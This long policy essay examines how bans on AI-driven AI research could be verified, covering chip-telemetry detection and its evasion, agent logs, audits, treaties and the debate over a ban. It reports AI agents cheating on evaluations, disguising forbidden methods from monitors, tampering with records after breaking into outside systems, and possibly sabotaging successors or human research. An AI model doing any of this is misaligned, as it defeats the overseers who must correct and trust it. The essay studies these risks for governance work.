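If an engineer approves a change to training code after 14 seconds, the laboratory's records will include the engineer's name and the time of approval. An inspector who arrives a year later also needs to know things such as whether the engineer or a model chose the method, and whether the approval came before the work. Most of the proposed rules depend on facts like these.

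| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What the enforcer would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing line | National regulators, under an international audit | Whether people approved and assisted each improvement |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, with an international commission checking on countries | How much of the research an AI did |
| Global Call's example | National regulators and an international verification body | Whether somebody authorised a significant improvement |
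| MIRI draft treaty | A technical body with American and Chinese inspectors | Where the chips are, what they compute and what the research is about |
| Amodei's waiting period | US regulators | Which model did each development task, and when |
| UK bill | The Home Secretary | Whether a person specified or approved each material stage beforehand |

Asilomar's Principle 22 and the Statement on Superintelligence do not specify who would enforce them. For every proposal in the table except the MIRI draft, compliance depends on how a laboratory did its research, which testing the finished model would not show.

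### Why a training threshold misses the agents

AI chips are used both to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. A compute threshold usually counts only training. An AI agent that reads the results of an experiment, plans the next one and writes the code is doing inference, just like a chatbot answering a customer's question. A laboratory could run thousands of these agents for a year without their planning and coding adding to the count. The threshold would apply only when the laboratory trained the model that the agents had designed.

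The agents' experiments often involve only a little training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP. ControlAI's training licence would begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Even the MIRI draft, which Scher co-wrote, requires no report below 10²² FLOP.

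Inspectors could still examine large training runs. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers eventually need bigger runs to find out which ones to keep. Scher suggests that inspectors, or software acting for them, read the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. This could expose a secret project if it used its discoveries on the largest computers, but it would not show whether a person or an AI agent made them.

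### Reading a chip from the outside

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an inspector could tell that a chip was training without seeing the code or the data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects AI training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Using readings taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. About 3 percent of the harmless runs set off a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the software. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises. The method also needs hardware that prevents the chip's owner from faking the readings.

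An external sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software identified the type of work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is easy to recognise partly because the chip updates the model's weights at regular intervals during training.

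Both pairs of researchers built their software to recognize what training looks like, so it could miss training disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of a chip doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

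At that false-alarm rate, inspectors monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, so nobody knows whether the rate would hold. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the owner secretly trained a model while inspectors were making that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training.

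None of these methods detects automated AI research. Kimpson counted inference as permitted work, so agents designing a model's successor would pass the check. The other two experiments also test whether a chip is training a model, not what anyone is using a model for.

### Evidence from inside the laboratory

Scher's paper is the most direct study of how to verify limits on AI research. It lists 28 possible methods, most of which have not been tested for this purpose. The table groups the methods that could show what agents are doing.

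| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes | Who or what wrote each change, who approved it and when | False entries and work outside the records | Laboratories keep such records, but inspectors need a way to trust them |
| Logs of agent activity | What the agents were working on | Disguised research and unmonitored chips | Companies already scan for banned uses, but cannot easily prove that they scan everything |
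| Resident auditors | How teams work from day to day | Projects at undeclared sites | Nuclear regulators already use them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects with very few staff | Ready to use |
| Accounting for chips | How much computing power goes to research agents | What the agents are researching | Needs substantial development |

Anthropic already attributes merged code to Claude or to people, so a laboratory can label who wrote what. But an engineer could submit a model's code under their own name, and a company could rewrite its records before an inspection. Scher suggests a digitally signed ledger in which a company would regularly deposit a hash computed from its records. If somebody later altered a record, the hashes would no longer match. Matching hashes would prove that the records had not changed since the deposit, but not that they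 were accurate.

To enforce a rule that requires advance approval, such as the UK bill's, inspectors could ask laboratories to register their research plans, then compare the date of each plan with the date of the first experiment. Scher points out that registration would also make violations harder to excuse, because a laboratory doing forbidden work would either have avoided the system or received a mistaken approval. But research is hard to predict, and agents may abandon a registered plan within hours.

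Agent logs are the most direct record of the work a ban would cover. They contain the instructions people gave, the tools the agents used and the results. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, could search them for AI research. Scher expects that adding this category to companies' existing filters would be easy, but that proving to outsiders that the filters cover every chip would be hard. Amodei's waiting period would need a simpler check, since the log would mainly have to show that the newest model did no development work. Someone would still have to judge what the work was for, because of the exceptions for safety research.

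An AI system could read a company's code and logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to trust that system, and a model able to deceive its evaluators could defeat the arrangement. The Beijing signatories tried to address this weakness with their red line on deception.

Auditors based in the laboratory could question an odd record on the day it appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have a similar role but need the company's consent, so Anthropic could drop one of METR's planned checks.

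Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its records. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes adapting this programme to AI. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. That would be cheap, but a determined and competent violator could get around it. These methods become less effective as AI agents replace staff, though inspectors can log everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy.

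Chip accounting would work like a stock check. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and declares that 60,000 serve customers, 30,000 train models and 10,000 run its own agents. If its customers' requests could keep only 45,000 chips busy, inspectors would ask what the other 15,000 were doing. Even an honest answer would show only how much automated research the company was doing. A regulator would still need logs or records to find out whether people had approved it.

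### Secret sites and immature tools

All these methods except interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work require the laboratory to be known already. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Until AI can do research alone, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips, and either could reveal it. After that, it needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Eight chips are enough for many experiments, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

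A ban could work without catching everyone. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authorities would enforce the ban. The estimate is most plausible for large companies with offices and shareholders. Domestic criminal penalties would do little to deter a government running its own secret project.

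*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent that might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people work on AI verification worldwide, and judge that none of the technology is mature. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, researchers have proposed many methods but have rarely worked out how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

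Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of companies, philanthropists and the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, to develop the tools. It would give competing teams small clusters of chips, have them sign mock agreements and award prizes to teams that cheat undetected or prove that another team cheated. It would also help build a data centre whose work outsiders could check. Without such tools, they warn, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, since governments can more easily see that a data centre has shut down than tell what it is computing.

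### What governments can see now

Regulators usually learn about a model when a company releases it. They get no such signal about a model the company keeps for its own research, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that governments generally lack basic information about how companies use AI internally. The European Union has partly recognised the problem. Its code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The code has made it more urgent to settle how far the EU's AI Act applies to models that never leave the company.

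Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring standard reports on three subjects:

- how likely an intelligence explosion is, including how a company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers
- whether one is beginning, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement
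- how well people oversee the work, including who decides to give AI systems a larger role and what incidents have occurred

They would send these reports to governments and outside auditors. They also suggest evaluating models before companies use them internally, and preparing ways for data centres to pause particular automated research jobs. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

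*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a simpler system in which a company would write a system card before using a new model internally, as it does for a public release, and show it to selected government bodies. It could also show them its rules on which employees may use the model and for what. Officials would know what the model could do, but not what the agents did with it.

Fist and colleagues prefer companies to publish data on their automation voluntarily, and would legally require public disclosure only of information about managing risks. They support parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bill would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such reports might alert officials to a dangerous programme, but they would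 not show whether a person had approved each stage.

Someone would also have to decide which reports call for action. The Institute for Security and Technology is working on this through its initiative on self-improvement, which aims to define risk thresholds, a procedure for raising the alarm about systems that can modify their own behaviour, and guidance on managing the risks. The institute expects self-improvement to come from many small gains in models and the software around them rather than a single breakthrough, so a threshold would have to track the accumulated change. The initiative's web page listed no results in August 2026.

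### Which treaty the problem resembles

Campaigners often cite arms control as proof that rivals can check on each other. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties deal with very different kinds of evidence.

Nuclear inspectors can track the enriched uranium or plutonium a country needs to make a bomb, because both are scarce and producing either takes large, specialised plants. The IAEA also reads published science for signs of undeclared work, and national intelligence services help to track the material. ControlAI and the Global Call's organisers take the IAEA as their model because large training runs also depend on a scarce material, advanced chips. The comparison fits automated research less well, because the chips are legal and the forbidden activity is one of their many uses.

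The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry whose ordinary products can also be useful for weapons. Its inspectors can examine records and interview staff. A member state can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, although no state has ever done so. By contrast, the MIRI draft would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical inspectors' best-known success is overseeing the destruction of declared stockpiles, but AI research has no stockpile to destroy.

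The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Much of the equipment and knowledge used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons, so anyone inspecting a lab may have to judge what its scientists intend. Automated AI research most resembles this case. The same staff, agents and chips can switch within a day from building a shopping assistant to building a more capable successor, and a small group can do important experiments.

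AI research would be easier to inspect than biological research because it takes place on computers, which can record every instruction and result, while a biologist can work at a bench without leaving a detailed trace. A treaty on automated research would face the same verification problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could use the methods of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspectors who read records, question staff and arrive at short notice. It would also need a way to find undeclared chips.

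### The accord and the US-China dialogue

In late 2026 the two countries whose laboratories matter most were discussing AI without discussing inspections.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine some of the records that a ban would rely on. But the accord is voluntary, so the government could not take a company to court for refusing to comply.

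Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

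Shared testing methods would help with a ban on a capability, because both countries would need to agree on what counts as the ability to improve AI. Tests before release would not cover a model's earlier use inside the laboratory. The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own failures, so it cannot reveal a violation that a government wants to hide.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that both governments promised more cooperation on AI but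 announced no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The principle resembles the Beijing line's requirement for human approval, but Bessent did not mention any way to check that it was being followed.

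The dispute over chips makes verification harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. As Chinese chips replace American ones, the United States has fewer sales records showing where China's computing power is, and China has little reason to let inspectors into its new factories while the restrictions last.

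According to Fist and colleagues, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking if governments wanted an agreement before the verification tools were ready. They recommend that American agencies start tracking foreign data centres now, using satellite images, infrared sensors and chip supply records. These could help find a large undeclared site. To learn what the AI agents running there were doing, the agencies would need an informant or access to the computers.

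## Whether AI-driven AI research should be banned at all

Supporters of a ban think the danger of an AI research process that nobody controls is a strong enough reason for governments to put inspectors in laboratories and spy on foreign data centres. Many of their critics share this fear, but doubt that such a process is close, or that a ban would prevent it without unacceptable drawbacks.

### The case for a ban

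Supporters of a ban start from the fact that people check work more slowly than AI agents produce it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge that companies have almost finished handing over the work of research to AI, are quickly handing over the job of reviewing it and may soon begin handing over decisions about what to do next. They calculate from Anthropic's figures that people look at about one in a million agent transcripts. This understates human review because it counts only monitoring for bad behaviour, and engineers also read some of the agents' code.

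Competition encourages companies to remove the people who still take part in AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work tenfold. The project now takes 19 days, 10 of which are human work. Even infinitely fast agents could save only another 9 days, so the company gains more by eliminating the human work. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

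Handing over the work could also hide mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that people who do less research may lose the expertise to notice problems. If an AI agent had goals that its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to the successor it was helping to train and tamper with the tests meant to reveal them. Pistillo and colleagues call this possibility a "misalignment cycle". They also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

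The second argument for a ban on automated research is that it would take effect before the most dangerous systems exist, while people can still correct a violation. Pistillo and colleagues describe the incidents of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems, as "bounded" losses of control, meaning that people can still contain them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Supporters of a ban do not want to wait and see whether people could contain much more capable agents.

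Finally, governments may be unable to negotiate once the loop has started. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking and warn that "the window for action may close". A country with a small lead has a reason to accept limits, because it could lose that lead. If the loop made its lead decisive, it would have much less reason to bargain, and its rivals might threaten to attack before then.

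Chan and colleagues want ways to pace and constrain automated research, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report on it, but neither group asks for a ban. Campaigners draw a stricter conclusion from similar evidence. For example, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to the world leaders' September 2026 call by demanding immediate limits.

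### The explosion may not come

If the feedback loop from AI improving AI is weak, a ban would delay useful technology to prevent something that was not going to happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the loop's strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

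In their loop, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these three links, and it has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

- **From research to algorithms.** Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, so the strength is about 1.
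- **From algorithms to capability.** The measure here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- **From capability to research.** Nobody has measured this directly. For the loop to reach 1, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive, because 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

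Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the third link. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of roughly 0.56. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made the engineers about ten times as productive.

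The survey answer is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. Their figure for the first link relies on estimates from 2024, before companies spent much on running AI researchers. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

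Even a real acceleration might be narrow or short-lived. AI could improve quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without making similar progress in biology. The easy gains could also run out. If one step in training already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which also seemed reassuring at first. But in November METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional.

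Ball reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought the new estimate wasn't rigorous enough, partly because of Anthropic's cuts, or attributed the gains to the company's spending on computing power. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public.

A doubling in the rate of progress would not prove that an explosion had begun. Under the formulas in the Cunningham paper, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would double that rate for as long as outside inputs kept growing at their usual pace. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would slow again.

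Supporters of a ban have two good replies. One is that weakened oversight is dangerous even without an explosion, as Pistillo and colleagues argue. The other is that a measurement of today's partly automated research is weak evidence about research that AI does alone. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, after full automation, each 1 percent increase in research effort would improve AI software by 1.2 to 1.9 percent. At those rates, and with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

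Bottlenecks are likely, though. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and experiments may need more computing power as models grow. The calculations make an explosion in 2026 unlikely but give little reassurance about 2028.

### Safety research needs the same automation

If people have to do all alignment research themselves, a ban could delay the remedy along with the danger.

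The best evidence for this objection comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. The procedure for each fault was:

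1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.
3. Each one proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data.
4. An approved method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. It disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

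The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the automated researchers had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. But the comparison favours the machines, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

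In another test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour, against 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is closer to the situation that matters most, in which an existing model helps make its successor safe.

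The study covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure. An automated researcher cannot work towards a better score on a fault that has no test. The improvements also might not survive further training. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The monitors might have missed a system that hid its cheating better.

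Chen and colleagues themselves provide the best reply to the objection, warning that safety may improve more slowly than capability. The harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which slows each experiment. The same procedure can also make a model more capable if someone replaces the safety tests with programming tests. Allowing all automated research could therefore widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can make safe.

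A ban could also allow this work with human approval. Spending half an hour reviewing each of the 1,601 methods would have taken a person about 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, which is a lot of work but possible for one study. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on all automated safety research but much weaker against a rule requiring human approval.

### A ban binds those who comply

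If a careful company is six months ahead and keeps its present pace, a careless rival that uses automation to go twice as fast will catch up in six months. A ban that only careful developers obeyed would then put the most careless one in front. IFP's conditional version of pacing avoids a ban, and one of IFP's criteria for any policy is that it should not disadvantage cautious companies and countries.

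This is a serious problem for a national ban such as the UK bill. The bill's supporters want an international ban, which would help only if rival governments complied. Whether they would comply depends on what each thinks it could gain by cheating.

Many people compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Salib (2024) suggests in a footnote to *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag if he trusts the other to help. If runaway AI would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else, a government that was sure its rivals had stopped would prefer to stop too. The main task would then be to provide that assurance through inspections.

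The reply fails if a government believes it could control AI systems that improve AI and use them to dominate its rivals, because that government would have a reason to cheat even if everyone else obeyed the treaty. In late 2026 the United States and China discussed human control of AI while competing over chips, which fits either a fear of losing control or a hope of dominating.

### AI systems might not want to improve themselves

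Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, mainly argues in his paper that AI systems that could improve themselves would often have good reason not to. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would behave.

He borrows three premises from the usual argument that advanced AI threatens people:

- A system can combine any level of ability with any goal, so a more capable system need not share its maker's goals.
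- Almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, so a more capable system with different goals is a dangerous competitor.
- Ensuring that a new system has the intended goals is very hard, and AI systems would find it about as hard as people do.

In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting instead. From the first system's point of view, the successor wastes metal it could have bent. The first system would run the same risk if it retrained itself, because it might no longer care about bending afterward.

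Whether a system would improve itself therefore depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve AI, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the risk to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI able to improve itself would already see the danger but have no way to remove it, so it would wait. Salib predicts that progress would level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The first few such systems might even cooperate to sabotage human research.

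Salib's argument is weakest when people order the improvement, as AI companies do today. Anthropic decides to train a new model, and its agents work on it because engineers tell them to. In the alignment study, Claude Sonnet 5 helped train a more capable model because researchers gave it that task. Salib's premises would matter here only if the agents refused or secretly did the work badly. A company would probably treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Secret sabotage would mean the company had already lost control of its research, and the Beijing statement's red line on deception is meant to prevent something similar.

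Salib accepts much of this. He writes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without its cooperation, including by running millions of copies of a human-level system that work together. In a footnote, he also warns that people could improve AI using AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. His argument is a reason to worry less about a system improving itself unprompted, but it does not weaken the case for limiting what companies tell their systems to do. He does not oppose regulation, but he wants regulators to pay more attention to other dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

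### A ban would catch ordinary software work

AI has helped improve AI for years, and some of that help is as routine as correcting a typo. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball uses the term "weak recursion" for the use of a technology as a key input to its own production. He fears that campaigners will come to treat all such use as suspect, much as parts of the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing all energy use. He also worries about lost progress in fields such as medicine. Ball writes in a personal capacity, but his employer, OpenAI, would have to obey a ban.

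The dispute over major and minor help in *A Narrow Path* shows that Ball has a point. The best reply is to regulate who is in control instead of how much the AI helps. Ball would support this. He calls handing AI companies over to AI a bad idea and wants laws that keep people in charge "not just in name but in actual fact".

Such a rule could follow the division that Pistillo and colleagues make. AI agents could write code and run experiments, but only people could set the direction of research or approve consequential steps, such as an expensive training run, a release or a reduction in monitoring. Ordinary programming would remain legal.

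This narrower rule would also achieve less. Agents could still do nearly all the research at full speed, and the people in charge might approve whatever the agents recommended because they had no time to do anything else. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first post in an Institute for Security and Technology series, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

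### Disagreements about facts

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes, or at least narrow them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can the loop sustain itself? | Trials that measure how much more research people complete with a newer model, and whether the gain reaches about 15 percent for each index point |
| Does a shortage of computing power hold research back? | Experiments that give teams different amounts of staff and computing power at random |
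| Can people still oversee the research? | Audits that plant known faults in agents' work and count how many the reviewers find |
| Can automated safety research keep up with capability? | Repeating the alignment study on faults that are hard to measure, and checking whether the gains survive further training |
| Would AI systems resist building successors? | Controlled tests in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to spoil its successor's training |
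| Would rival countries comply? | Trial inspections in which one side tries to hide a forbidden project |

Companies hold most of the data needed for the first two rows. As a cheaper substitute for the experiments on computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Like Chan and colleagues, they also want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending. Nobody outside the companies has figures for what running AI researchers costs.

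The answer may change while researchers are collecting the evidence. A loop strength of 0.56 for models released up to mid-2026 may be out of date by the time a government acts on it. According to a personal newsletter post by therandomarchivist, in *2027*, OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for self-improvement in November.

### Disagreements about risk

Two people could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about a ban. In August 2025, METR published a survey on whether the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times faster by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 8 percent. Of two people who accept the lower figure, one might think it too small to justify delaying new medicines, while the other might think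 it far too high if a rapid acceleration could lead to a permanent loss of control.

Supporters and critics of a ban disagree partly about how to compare the losses. Delay would hurt people who are ill now and might have been cured, many of whom would die waiting. A permanent loss of control of AI would harm everyone, including people not yet born. Supporters stress that governments can lift a ban but could not undo a loss of control. Critics answer that a state might abuse the power to stop research, and that such powers are hard to take back.

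The Beijing signatories and IFP also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories put it on developers, so uncertainty counts against going ahead. IFP's thresholds put it on governments, so research continues while the evidence is unclear.
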